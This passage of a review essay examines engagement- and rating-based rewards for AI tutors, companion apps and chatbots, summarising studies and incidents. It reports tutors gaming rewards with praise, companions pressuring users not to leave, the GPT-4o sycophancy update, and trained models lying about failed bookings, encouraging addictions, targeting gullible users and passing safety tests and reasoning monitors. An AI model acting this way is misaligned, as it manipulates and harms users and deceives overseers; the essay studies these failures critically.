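It is less clear how much the trained policy contributed. Students whose tutor skipped problems at random practised for 40.2 minutes and scored 0.644, which wasn't significantly lower than the score under the trained policy, although the trained policy produced more learning per hour. Alam and colleagues didn't test whether students remembered the material later, and some benefits of extra practice might only appear then.

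### What trials with real students show

A 2019 review of reinforcement learning for ordering lessons and exercises found 41 experiments with real learners. In 21, a trained policy beat every alternative the researchers tried. Ten found no significant difference, and only one found that an alternative did better. The others had mixed results or found a benefit only for weaker students.

The review gives reasons for caution. About 70% of the experiments that found a benefit compared the trained policy only with random ordering or with other trained policies that had no record of working well. Of 15 experiments in classroom settings, only three found a significant benefit overall.

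Success also depended on the subject. Trained policies beat the alternatives in 11 of 14 experiments on material such as vocabulary, where students learn separate pairs of items and psychologists have good models of forgetting. They never clearly beat all of them when topics built on each other, as in a course on fractions. Some of the unsuccessful projects had first tested their policy on a single model of a student, which overestimated the benefit.

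Weaker students may benefit most from these tutors. *Reinforcement Learning Tutor Better Supported Lower Performers in a Math Task* (2023) reports no significant benefit overall from a trained tutor that guided students through a maths story. But students who had scored 0 to 2 out of 8 beforehand gained more than two points on average in both of its studies. Very low scores tend to rise on a second test anyway, so the tutor probably caused only part of that gain.

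Most of these experiments rewarded learning, so they provide little evidence about tutors trained on engagement. One experiment in the review did train a policy to increase the number of levels players completed in an educational game. Players completed more levels, but the result doesn't show whether they learned more.

### A simulated tutor that chose praise

Olukola and Rahimi (2026), in *Pedagogical Safety in Educational Reinforcement Learning*, compared these rewards in a simulation. Their tutor taught Python programming, divided into 27 concepts, to struggling, average and advanced simulated students. At each step it chose one of eight actions, which they rated from 0 to 1 for how much thinking each one demands:

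- encouragement: 0
- a simple explanation: 0.2
- a hint: 0.3
- a detailed explanation: 0.4
- an example or a check of the student's knowledge: 0.5
- an exercise: 0.8
- a challenge: 1

Encouragement increased engagement the most, but it was designed to teach nothing. Olukola and Rahimi acknowledge that real encouragement can keep a struggling student going.

They trained four versions of the tutor. One was rewarded only for engagement and another only for mastery. The third was rewarded for a mix of mastery (weighted 0.5), engagement (0.3) and choosing suitable actions (0.2). The fourth had the same mixed reward, but it couldn't teach a concept before its prerequisites and had to meet a minimum level of demand. Each version ran for 30 sessions of 150 interactions, for a total of 18,000 interactions across the four versions.

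| Version | Encouragement | Exercises and challenges | Average mastery gain | Severity index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement only | 25.8% | 4.4% | 0.012 | 0.645 |
| Mixed reward | 32.6% | 7.6% | 0.013 | 0.317 |
| Mastery only | 1.9% | 9.4% | 0.018 | 0.105 |
| Mixed reward with constraints | 12.2% | 18.6% | 0.017 | 0.102 |

Surprisingly, the mixed reward led to more praise than the engagement reward did, even though mastery had the largest weight. This is probably because the components have different scales. The simulation multiplies engagement by 3, so praise can add up to 0.3 × 3 × 0.8 = 0.72 to the reward. It multiplies mastery by 100, but a typical step raises mastery by only about 0.01, which adds 0.5 × 100 × 0.01 = 0.5. Teaching can also produce some engagement, so praise won't always bring a higher reward, but the weights alone are a misleading guide to what the tutor will do.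 Olukola and Rahimi tested only one set of weights.

The difference between 25.8% and 32.6% may not mean much, because a few sessions dominated by one action could easily change the averages. Without the demand rule, some versions of the tutor settled on a single action early and repeated it for 85% to 93% of a session. That action was encouragement in one session and a simple explanation or an example in others.

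This tutor was also a bandit algorithm, so it optimized only the immediate reward. It praised students because praise scored highly on that reward, not to make them easier to satisfy later.

### The minimum-demand rule and the severity index

The demand rule requires an average of at least 0.4 over any ten interactions. It still allows frequent praise, because six rounds of encouragement and four challenges average 0.4. A tutor could also meet it with hard exercises on concepts the student already knows. In practice, the constrained version used a fairly even mix of all eight actions.

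The severity index is meant to be high when a tutor earns a lot of reward while teaching badly. It multiplies two numbers. The first is the tutor's total reward, as a fraction of the highest total among the four versions. The second combines how often the tutor broke each of three rules: students should make progress, demand should average at least 0.4, and engagement should not far exceed mastery. For the constrained version, the two numbers are 0.433 and 0.237, so its index is 0.102.

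The first number is questionable. The mastery version's total reward almost exactly matches its mastery gain on the simulation's scale, so the index seems to divide points for mastery by points for engagement. A version could then get a lower index just because its reward came in smaller units.

The second number favours the constrained version, because one of the three rules is the demand rule that version was forced to follow. Using only the other two rules and the same formula, the mastery and constrained versions both score about 0.29, while the mixed version scores 0.62. In this simulation, taking engagement out of the reward therefore worked about as well as adding constraints. Even on the full index, the difference between the mastery and constrained versions wasn't significant (p = 0.072).

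Another result casts some doubt on how well the demand rule worked. When Olukola and Rahimi removed the prerequisite constraint but kept the demand rule, the tutor fell below the minimum demand in 60% of ten-step periods, compared with 5.8% with both active. They suggest that the tutor's choices became less varied, but a rule enforced by the software should have prevented most of those violations anyway.

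The differences in learning were small. Mastery runs from 0 to 1 for each concept, so an average gain of 0.018 across 27 concepts adds up to about half a concept after 150 interactions. The constrained version's lead over the mixed one wasn't statistically significant for any type of student.

A mastery reward can also cause problems if the student model is too simple. In another 2026 simulation, a tutor earned points for correct quiz answers and a large bonus for mastery, and lost a point for each step. It got simulated students to mastery in about 25 steps instead of 37, but it relied heavily on quizzes and did less teaching and review. Real students would need that review because they forget things, which the simulated students never did.

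### Building the rules into training

*MC-CPO*, the paper on safer training for AI tutors mentioned near the start, keeps engagement as the reward but trains the tutor under constraints. The tutor can choose only concepts whose prerequisites the student has mastered. It also has limits on how often it can leave students without progress, demand too little of them or gain engagement without mastery. The penalty for exceeding a limit keeps rising until the tutor is back within it.

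Olukola and Rahimi use a small example to show why training a tutor under a constraint can work better than filtering out bad actions after training. The tutor can earn a reward of 1 for an action that teaches nothing or 0.6 for one that teaches. Ordinary training makes it choose the action that teaches nothing almost every time. If a filter then blocks that action, the tutor earns almost no reward, because it never learned to choose the one that teaches. A tutor trained under the constraint learns to choose the action that teaches and earns the 0.6.

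They also looked for engagement without learning in records from two real platforms, Junyi Academy in Taiwan and the Chinese mathematics platform behind the XES3G5M dataset. Correct answers that didn't raise the student's recorded mastery made up 26.5% of the interactions they analysed from Junyi and 3.1% of those from XES3G5M. These figures don't show that the students learned nothing, because a platform may require several correct answers before it raises a student's level, and some students will have been practising things they already knew.

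The researchers then trained tutors in simulators built from the two datasets. In these experiments, which involved no live students, training with the constraints increased mastery gain by 18.3% on Junyi and 54.0% on XES3G5M compared with ordinary training. It reduced the engagement reward by 3.1% and 7.0%, respectively.

The larger gain, on XES3G5M, is less trustworthy because the results for ordinary training exactly match those from an invented environment elsewhere in the paper, including the reward and all three measures of rule-breaking. Two different environments would be very unlikely to produce the same figures, so the test may not have used the real data as intended. On Junyi, none of the ten training runs met all three limits.

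### When practice scores and satisfaction mislead

The best-known evidence from real classrooms is a trial by Bastani and colleagues, *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (PNAS, 2025). Nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey practised mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, with a tutoring version, or with only their usual books and notes. The tutoring version had hints from teachers and instructions not to give away the answer.

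| Group | Practice score compared with usual materials | Later exam without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Tutoring version | 127% higher | No significant difference |

A company that judged these tools by practice scores would have considered both very successful. The tutoring version avoided most of the harm, but its very large gain in practice didn't carry over to the exam.

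The students misjudged the effect too. Those who had used the ordinary chatbot didn't think they had learned less, and those who had used the tutoring version overestimated how well they had done on the exam. Asking students how much they learned would therefore not have revealed the problem.

Students also misjudged how much they were learning before chatbots. Deslauriers and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning in response to being actively engaged in the classroom*, taught the same material in introductory physics classes at Harvard either through a polished lecture or by having students work through problems in groups. The students who worked through problems learned more but felt they had learned less, probably because struggling with a problem feels like failing to understand it. A tutor trained on student satisfaction could learn to spare students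 that struggle.

Schmucker and colleagues found that at CK-12, too, the confidence students reported at the end of each session had very little connection with any other measure of success. The software gives harder questions to students who are doing well, which may partly explain the weak connection.

We still have little good evidence about newer AI tools. A Stanford review of 1,686 papers, described in Education Week's *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning? The Answer Isn't So Simple* (2026), found only 52 that could test whether AI had caused a change in learning. AI tended to help more when it explained things or gave students practice than when it did their work, but explanations and practice didn't always help.

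Two trials from 2025 that measured learning directly were more encouraging. In *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*, Kestin and colleagues compared a carefully designed AI tutor with an active-learning physics class among 194 Harvard students. Students learned about twice as much with the tutor, in less time, and felt more engaged. So engagement and learning can rise together when a tutor's designers aim for learning. The test came soon after the lesson, so it provides little evidence of what students remembered months later.

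The other trial, by Google's LearnLM team and the education company Eedi, involved 165 students in British secondary schools. Human tutors checked the AI's messages before students saw them. When students tried new problems on the next topic, 66.2% succeeded after help from the AI, against 60.7% after help from human tutors alone. The difference is modest for such a small trial, but new problems are a good test because students can't solve them just by having been given the answers to earlier ones.

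Both trials used test results to judge a tutor but not to train it. The Dutch trial described earlier did retrain its system, but on grades given by another language model instead of test results.

### Duolingo's reminders

Duolingo has published unusually detailed accounts of how it uses engagement as a reward. *A Sleeping, Recovering Bandit Algorithm for Optimizing Recurring Notifications* (Yancey and Settles, 2020) describes how the company chooses the wording of its daily reminders. The algorithm receives a reward if the learner completes a lesson within two hours of a reminder. Because people tire of repeated messages, it lowers the score of a message the learner has seen recently and lets the score recover over time. Compared with an already strong system, it increased daily users by 0.5% and the retention of new users by 2%.

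This system steers when people practise, not what they study. Its reward is a closer proxy for learning than time spent in the app would be, but it doesn't measure what people learned in the lesson or whether they welcomed the reminder.

Duolingo has also judged parts of its teaching by engagement. *A Trainable Spaced Repetition Model for Language Learning* (Settles and Meeder, 2016) describes a model that predicts when a learner will forget a word, so that the app can bring it back in time. Settles and Meeder checked its predictions against learners' answers, but in the live test they reported a 12% increase in daily engagement. Well-timed reviews should help people remember more words, and people may well come back more often because the lessons work, but the increase in engagement can't show that this is the reason.

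### A student who quits learns nothing

Tutoring companies have a good reason to care about engagement. Most people who use a learning app do so voluntarily, and even the best lesson can't help someone who has deleted the app. The Python simulation couldn't show students quitting, because every session lasted 150 interactions however dull the tutor was.

Suppose a strict tutor teaches 2 units of material a week, but 20% of its remaining students quit after each week. A gentler tutor teaches 1.5 units a week and loses 5%. A third tutor, which only praises students, might lose none of them but would teach nothing. Over ten weeks, the strict tutor teaches an average of 8.9 units for each student who started, and the gentler one teaches 12.0.

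This is a reason to measure what a tutor has taught across everyone who started, including those who quit. Quitting then lowers the score because it cuts learning short, and keeping students busy without teaching them doesn't raise it. Adding a separate reward for engagement is easier, but it rewards praise whether or not anyone learns from it, as the mixed reward did in the simulation.

A few projects have come close to this approach. *Reinforcement Learning for the Adaptive Scheduling of Educational Activities* describes a system that assigns activities in an online course. Bassen and colleagues judged it on learning gains, the number of assignments and dropout together, and report that it compared well with two other ways of assigning work. In *Optimizing Representations and Policies for Question Sequencing using Reinforcement Learning*, the reward was the change in students' test scores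 from before the course to after it.

Students who quit rarely come back to take a test, so a company that tests only those who remain will overrate a tutor that drives the weaker ones away. The company could instead choose a random sample of everyone who signed up and pay them to take a test a few months later, whether or not they still use the app. This would give it far less data than a log of every tap, and the results would arrive too late to guide the next hint, but it could still use them to decide which version of the tutor to keep.

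## Companion apps trained to keep people talking

Developers have no agreed test for whether a companion is good company, so some have trained theirs on signs that people want to keep talking. Chai has published the clearest account of how to do this.

### How Chai chose its replies

In 2023 the replies of Chai's characters came from GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters. Chai had trained it further on novels, after finding that ordinary conversation data made it bland. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, explain how the company added a much smaller *reward model* to choose between possible replies:

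1. Label old replies. Software marks a past reply 1 if the user sent at least two more messages after it, and 0 otherwise. In a conversation with 11 replies, the first nine get a 1 and the last two get a 0.
2. Train the reward model. It learns to predict the label from a reply and the conversation leading up to it.
3. Write several replies. Each time a user sends a message, the chatbot produces four candidates.
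4. Send the candidate with the highest score. The user never sees the other three.

Nobody has to read or rate anything, so the labels are cheap and plentiful. Chai Research, the company behind the app, says in a blog post it was sending over 70 million replies a day. Users asked for a different reply about 14 million times a day and ended about 6 million conversations, but left only 700,000 star ratings.

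The labels don't record why people stop. A reply gets the same label whether the user left because their bus arrived or because they were bored, although chance interruptions should roughly cancel out over millions of conversations. A more serious problem is that a reply gets a 0 if it calms a user enough to go to sleep or persuades them to ring a friend, so the reward model learns to score similar replies lower.

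Chai tested three versions of the reward model on new users for 30 days and compared them with the same chatbot without a reward model. It measured retention as the share of new users who were active on day 30.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retention |
|---|---|---|
| The user will continue | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user won't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
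| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes. If 10% of users were normally active on day 30, the best version would raise that to about 13%. The abstract also gives a gain in conversation length of "up to 70%", but the largest gain in the detailed results is 54%, which came from combining the reward model with a different version of the chatbot.

Conversation length was a poor guide to retention. The version that lengthened conversations most had the smallest effect on whether people came back. This is mildly reassuring, because it suggests that people are more likely to return to an app whose replies they like than to one that is merely hard to leave.

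However, Chai trained each reward model on what users did next, then judged the versions by what users did a month later. An outer loop like this can favour a version that steers users, even if nobody designed it to. Irvine and colleagues' results don't show whether that happened.

The change in individual replies would be hard to spot by reading chats. If every reply has the same chance of keeping the user in the conversation, an average of 11 replies implies a chance of 90.9%. Raising that chance to just 92.6% would make conversations 23.6% longer.

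Each tenfold increase in the reward model's training data added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length, more than twice as much as making the reward model ten times larger. Choosing from 16 candidates instead of four also lengthened conversations, by about 14%, but it cost more and slowed the app down. A one-second delay shortened conversations by 3%.

### What companies have said since

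Chai has continued in the same direction. *Blending Is All You Need* (2024), a paper on combining several of Chai's models, measures engagement as the average time spent per visiting user. The technology podcast Latent Space reports, in its introduction to an interview with Chai's founder, that the company had cut its live tests of new models from three or four weeks to three or four hours. Tests that short can't measure whether people return after a month, so they must rely on a measure available within hours.

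Chai Research's *AI Post Training* describes sustained reinforcement learning on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters. The 2023 system only selected among replies, whereas reinforcement learning changes the model that writes them. The page also describes a talk by one of Chai's researchers on how the company develops its models, "optimizing for user retention".

Replika and Character.AI have said much less. In a post about safety, Replika says it plans to use more advanced reinforcement learning from human feedback. Masters of Scale's *Replika is building your next friend* lists "human flourishing instead of addiction" among the topics of an interview. We can't tell from either what reward the company uses. The venture capital firm a16z, which invested in Character.AI, wrote that companies able to create a "magical data feedback loop" from user engagement to their models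 would be among the biggest winners. This is an investor's argument for the business and doesn't show how Character.AI trained its chatbot.

Meta has been more open about the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the underlying model, eight of which Meta developed after the public launch in July 2024. The stated goal was to improve engagement, measured as breadth and depth. *Breadth* is roughly how regularly people chat during a week, averaged over everyone in the test. *Depth* is how much they chat, averaged only over those who chat at all. In week-long tests, seven of the eight post-launch versions improved engagement, by up to 8.8% for breadth and 19.4% for depth.

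Using both measures is a partial safeguard. Depth alone could rise because casual users had left, but breadth would then tend to fall.

Meta's main reward came from trained annotators, who chose the more engaging of two replies. The team also trained models on users' behaviour, including one that predicted whether the user would continue within ten minutes, but found them too easy to exploit for direct reinforcement learning. For example, a model could become more accurate by recognizing the type of conversation, such as romantic role-play, without judging the reply. Meta therefore used its predictions of whether users would continue only to help pick replies for the training data, which reduces their influence but doesn't remove it.

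Version 12 failed in the live test, where depth fell by 2.9% and breadth hardly changed, even though a reward model rated its replies higher than the previous version's in 70.7% of comparisons. Successful versions usually scored between 50% and 65%, and Meta now treats scores above 65% as a warning. This rule can catch a chatbot that scores well without engaging people, but not one that engages people in a way that is bad for them, because that would count as a success in the live test.

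### How companions respond to a goodbye

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) found that nearly a quarter of users of three apps said goodbye to their companion before closing the app, and then examined how the companions replied.

The researchers collected 200 replies from each of six companion apps. A simulated user exchanged four messages with the companion and then said something like "I think I'll log off now." The researchers call these messages "real farewells" in the abstract, although no real users sent them. Two people sorted the companions' replies into six tactics that the researchers consider manipulative.

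In the October 2025 version of the paper, 37.4% of replies from five of the apps used at least one of these tactics. The figure in an earlier version was 43%. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on mental health and wellness, used none of them. Including it would lower the average to 31.2%.

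To test whether the tactics work, the researchers had 1,161 adults talk for 15 minutes to Jessie, a chatbot built on GPT-4. Each person then said goodbye and received either a neutral reply or one of five manipulative ones. In a separate experiment, 1,137 adults read a similar exchange from a fictional app and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to stop using it.

| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds stayed | Intent to stop using the app |
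|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | – | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |
| Demands an answer | 20% | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| "I want to say one more thing" | 16% | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 13% | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |

The remaining tactic was to ignore the goodbye. It made up 3% of manipulative replies, and the experiments didn't include it.

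De Freitas and colleagues report that these replies increased activity after the goodbye by up to 14 times. (The averages in the table give a ratio of nearly 16 for messages.) The ratio is so large because people who got a neutral reply sent almost no further messages. In absolute terms, the most effective reply added about three messages and 80 seconds.

The promise of "one more thing" kept people talking out of curiosity rather than enjoyment, while several of the other replies angered people, who wrote back to object. In another experiment, with 1,160 adults, people who got the "one more thing" reply rated their curiosity at about 68 out of 100, against 51 for those who got a neutral goodbye. Both groups rated how much they expected to enjoy continuing at about 57. The reply worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after 15, so it didn't depend on a long relationship.

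The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people had kept writing after a manipulative reply. In 75% of them, the person repeated that they wanted to leave. Many replied out of politeness. A company would record all of these messages as engagement.

Training on 30-day retention might give users some protection, since a company that annoys people will lose them. In the ratings, people were much more likely to say they would stop using an app whose companion grabbed them or begged them to stay. But the "one more thing" reply, which kept people longest, didn't increase their intention to leave at all. Training on retention might therefore remove the clumsy tactics and keep the most effective one. This is uncertain, because people rated a single message from an app they had never used, and they might well tire of getting the same one every night.

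De Freitas and colleagues show what the apps do but leave open whether the cause is training, developers' instructions to the model or something else. Chai's 2023 labels would have favoured these tactics, since a reply that draws two more messages gets a 1 and a polite goodbye usually gets a 0. Yet Chai had the lowest rate of the five apps that used them. A model could also have learned the tactics from novels, where characters beg each other to stay, without being rewarded for using them. Comparing one app's replies to goodbyes before and after retention training would be a much better test of whether training is the cause.

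### Whether people change with use

The farewell experiments measured a few minutes of behaviour. The effects of using a companion for months are harder to measure, partly because lonely people have more reason to use one.

In the Gallup survey of 15- to 22-year-olds described earlier, those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness. That could be true even if companions reduce loneliness. Suppose 40 of 100 lonely people use a companion, as do 20 of 100 people who aren't lonely. If the companion cures 10 of the lonely users, 30 of the 60 users are still lonely (50%), compared with 60 of the 140 non-users (43%).

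Randomized trials avoid this problem because participants don't choose their own condition. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang and colleagues (2025) had 981 people use ChatGPT for four weeks, and the participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages with it. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

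The type of chatbot and the type of conversation had no significant effect on these outcomes. People who used the chatbot more did worse on all four, whichever group they were in. But people chose how much to use it, so this finding is a correlation, like the survey's. Someone having a bad month might both talk to ChatGPT more and see friends less. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using one at all made people more or less lonely.

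Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, varied the companion's manner more precisely. They found a pattern in the internal activity of Llama 3.1, an open language model, that corresponds to seeking a relationship with the user. By adding or subtracting this pattern, called a steering vector because it steers the model, they made five versions of the companion, from cold and formal to very warm. A preliminary study with 297 people confirmed that users noticed the gradations and that the model stayed coherent.

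In the main trial, 2,028 UK adults talked to one of the five versions for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. Relationship-seeking versions were appealing at first but became less so over time. Meanwhile, signs of attachment grew, and people became more interested in having an AI companion in future. The conversations had no detectable benefit for their psychological or social health.

People can come to want a companion more while enjoying it less and gaining nothing measurable from it. This resembles an easy-to-satisfy state because, if the companion is rewarded for return visits, a user who comes back out of attachment earns it as much reward as one who comes back because the conversations help.

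Appeal and attachment were both highest with moderately warm versions, not the warmest. A company that adjusted warmth to make its companion as appealing as possible could therefore come close to maximizing attachment unintentionally.

In experiments described in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025), De Freitas and colleagues report that talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to a person, and more than watching YouTube videos. Loneliness also fell over a week of use. Zhao and colleagues, however, report that people who stopped using AI became less lonely and spent more time with others.

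These results may be compatible because they concern different questions. A conversation can make someone feel less lonely that evening and still take up time they would have spent with friends. Kirk and colleagues mainly compared warmer companions with colder ones, so their trial is better evidence for the effects of warmth than for those of having a companion at all.

None of these studies compared a retention-trained companion with the same companion before that training. The test of Ash, the mental-health chatbot, came closest, but it didn't measure symptoms of depression. The two four-week trials involved fairly short conversations. They provide little evidence about people who talk to a companion for hours a day, or about children.

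### Character.AI's bankruptcy and the sale of users' chats

A company must store users' responses to train on them. According to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats*, people talk with Character.AI's characters for weeks or months, and the company stores every exchange on its servers.

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026. It had removed open-ended chats for users under 18 the year before, and faced allegations that its chatbots had encouraged sexual conversations and discussions of self-harm with minors. Two days after the filing, a group of state attorneys general told the court that any sale would have to address the protection of minors and users' privacy, according to Law360's *AGs Say Character.AI Chats Must Be Protected In Ch. 11 Sale*. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) says their notice put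 the app's audience at more than 20 million people a month.

The company nevertheless planned to include users' data in an auction on December 1. *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* (Giella) counts 41 states and the District of Columbia among the opponents. The data included the chats of 2.1 million minors, according to *Character.AI 'promised users they would never sell' data, AGs say* (Constantin, 2026). At that point, the only disclosed bidder was a company set up the day before Character.AI picked it. *State AGs are trying to stop Character.AI from auctioning off users' chat* (Bell, 2026) reports that officials said the sale would include explicit conversations with children.

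The states asked the bankruptcy court to change the terms of the auction. In a statement that Giella quotes, Maryland's attorney general, Anthony Brown, objected that Character.AI was offering children's conversations "to the highest bidder without instituting meaningful safeguards".

Users could always stop talking to Character.AI, but stopping didn't give them control over what they had already said. The promise that the states cite came from a company that later ran out of money, and its creditors stood to gain from selling whatever was valuable. Chai's results suggest that old chats are valuable because having more of them made its reward model better at keeping people talking. Whoever buys such an archive also gets a record of which replies kept each person in the app.

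## Chatbots trained on users' ratings

Chai trained its companions on whether people kept talking. Many chatbots also let people rate a reply with a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down or a heart, and a company can use these ratings as a reward. This can reward replies that are bad for people, because people can like such replies. Ratings still look safer than time spent, because people have to like a reply and not just keep talking.

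### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered people and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. (*Sycophancy* is a chatbot's tendency to flatter users or agree with them too much.) That Sunday night, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

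OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning on several reward signals. These cover qualities such as whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, and OpenAI decides how much each signal counts. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and other features. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

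A new signal can have this effect even if the old one stays the same. Suppose an honest reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on the ratings signal, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. The flattering reply scores higher overall only when ratings make up more than a third of the total weight. In its account, OpenAI doesn't give the real weights and says only that ratings "likely" amplified the problem, so it is hard to know how much they contributed.

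The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were mostly concerned about its tone and style. No test before release specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the positive response from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

The user trial was unlikely to reveal the problem because it measured much the same thing as the new reward. OpenAI judges these trials by thumbs ratings, which of two replies people prefer, and how they use the product. If people give flattery a thumbs-up, training on ratings produces more flattery, and a trial that counts ratings then shows an improvement.

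OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and give more weight to hands-on testing. It also committed to blocking a release over problems with a model's behaviour, even when user trials look good. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. As with clickbait, measuring long-term satisfaction should help if people get tired of flattery, but not if they come to expect it.

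### Training on simulated ratings

Flattery is a fairly mild result. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether training on ratings could teach a chatbot to do serious harm. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that had already had safety training, and repeated four steps:

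1. **Collect conversations.** The model replied to users whose situations another language model had invented. There were about 128,000 of these situations across the experiments.
2. **Rate them.** A language model playing the user rated the replies from 1 to 10.
3. **Pick the extremes.** The researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-ups and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-downs.
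4. **Retrain.** They made replies like those in the first group more likely and replies like those in the second less likely, then started again with the new version.

They did this in four settings.

| Setting | What users rated highly | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Support for a harmful habit, such as gambling or drinking | To encourage the habit and leave out its consequences |
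| Booking | Not hearing that the booking tool had failed | To say that the booking had worked, change the subject or talk the user out of it |
| Advice | Conversations in which they went ahead with something harmful and enjoyed it | To play down the risks so that they would go ahead |
| Politics | Agreement with their views | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The original model behaved well in most of these conversations, although it already tended to agree with people about politics. Harmful replies appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a lottery addiction was thinking of taking medicine from work to sell. The trained model called this a temporary loan and praised her for being proactive. Williams and colleagues found similar changes in Google's Gemma-2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters.

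The booking setting shows why the timing of a rating matters. The user can't see that the tool has failed and gives a rating before arriving at the hotel, when a false confirmation still looks like a real one.

Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some details are unrealistic. The booking tool always failed, and users in the advice setting had a good experience whenever they did the harmful thing. The experiments show that ordinary training can produce this behaviour, but not how often it would happen in a real product.

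### Targeting 2% of users

In the first experiments, every user rewarded harmful replies. This is especially unrealistic for therapy conversations, where many people would prefer honest advice. Williams and colleagues therefore divided the therapy users into two groups. "Gameable" users gave high ratings to replies that encouraged their habits, while the others rated good advice highly. The model saw a short profile of each user, which suggested that gameable users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot and that the others were independent.

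Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to recognize them and encourage their habits. It gave everyone else appropriate advice.

A simple example shows why this pays. The ratings here are invented:

| Reply | Gameable users (2%) | Other users (98%) |
|---|---|---|
| Encourages the habit | 9 | 2 |
| Gives good advice | 4 | 8 |

Giving everyone good advice gets an average rating of 7.92, encouraging everyone gets 2.14, and encouraging only the gameable users gets 8.02. The gain over giving everyone good advice is just 0.1, but it doesn't lower other users' ratings. Training can change how the model replies to people who seem gullible without changing how it replies to anyone else.

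The model does need good clues. With these ratings, encouragement gets a higher expected rating only if the chance that a user is gameable is above about 55%. If 2% of all users are gameable, a clue has to be about 59 times as common among them as among other users to reach that threshold. A profile that calls someone gullible might be strong enough, but one anxious message probably isn't.

Williams and colleagues tried other clues in experiments where half the users were gameable. Without profiles, the model could still tell the groups apart, although it needed a second turn when their messages were very similar. In another version, the profiles differed only in the user's favourite colour, red for gameable users and blue for the others. The model learned faster to target users who liked red than users described as gullible. The researchers suggest that the word "gullible" may have made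 the original model more careful.

When both groups sent identical opening messages, 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with other users were harmful. A model that can't reliably distinguish the two groups can therefore harm people who would never have rewarded it for doing so.

The simulated users' preferences stayed fixed throughout training, so the model was finding users who were already easy to satisfy, not making them easier to satisfy. Williams and colleagues call this "feedback gaming". Real chatbots that remember past conversations may have plenty of clues about which users are easy to satisfy. OpenAI says memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it has no evidence of a broad effect.

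### Why average test scores miss the harm

Williams and colleagues gave their trained models two public tests of sycophancy and one of toxic language. Even models trained only on gameable users often scored about the same as the original model. When 2% of the therapy users were gameable, the trained models scored the same as the original.

One reason is that rare behaviour barely changes an average. If 2% of users were gameable, and a model harmed 90% of them and nobody else, only 1.8% of its conversations would be harmful. The other reason is that a test may lack the cues that trigger the behaviour. One of the sycophancy tests asks quiz questions and sometimes adds a remark such as "I think the answer is", followed by a wrong answer. A model that encourages gullible gamblers may still answer these questions correctly.

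Testers could look for the problem by trying the model with the same kinds of users as in its training. The developer knows which kinds those were, but outside evaluators usually don't.

Reading the model's reasoning may not help much either. When the researchers told a trained model to write out its reasons before replying, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. In one case it wrote that a man trying to stay off methamphetamine needed the drug to keep his job. When the same man's profile described him as open to other ways of managing stress, the model advised him against taking it. A monitor that looked only for signs of bad intent could miss reasoning like this. It is also unclear whether the written reasons produced the advice.

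### Safety data and filtering

Developers can mix examples of safe behaviour into training. Williams and colleagues tried this for therapy conversations, using up to 75% safety data, and it reduced the harm only slightly. But it improved the models' scores on the public tests, which made them look safer than they were.

The researchers also had another language model remove conversations it judged harmful before each round of training. This helped in some settings, but no version of the filter worked well in all of them. In the booking setting, the filter could stop the model from inventing successful bookings, but the model then learned to talk people out of booking. That is harder to detect because raising doubts about the weather at someone's destination can be good advice.

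Even when the filter caught most of the obvious harm, some borderline conversations got through. In therapy talk and politics, these were enough for the model to learn clearly harmful behaviour. Users still reward similar behaviour that a filter misses.

### From simulated users to real people

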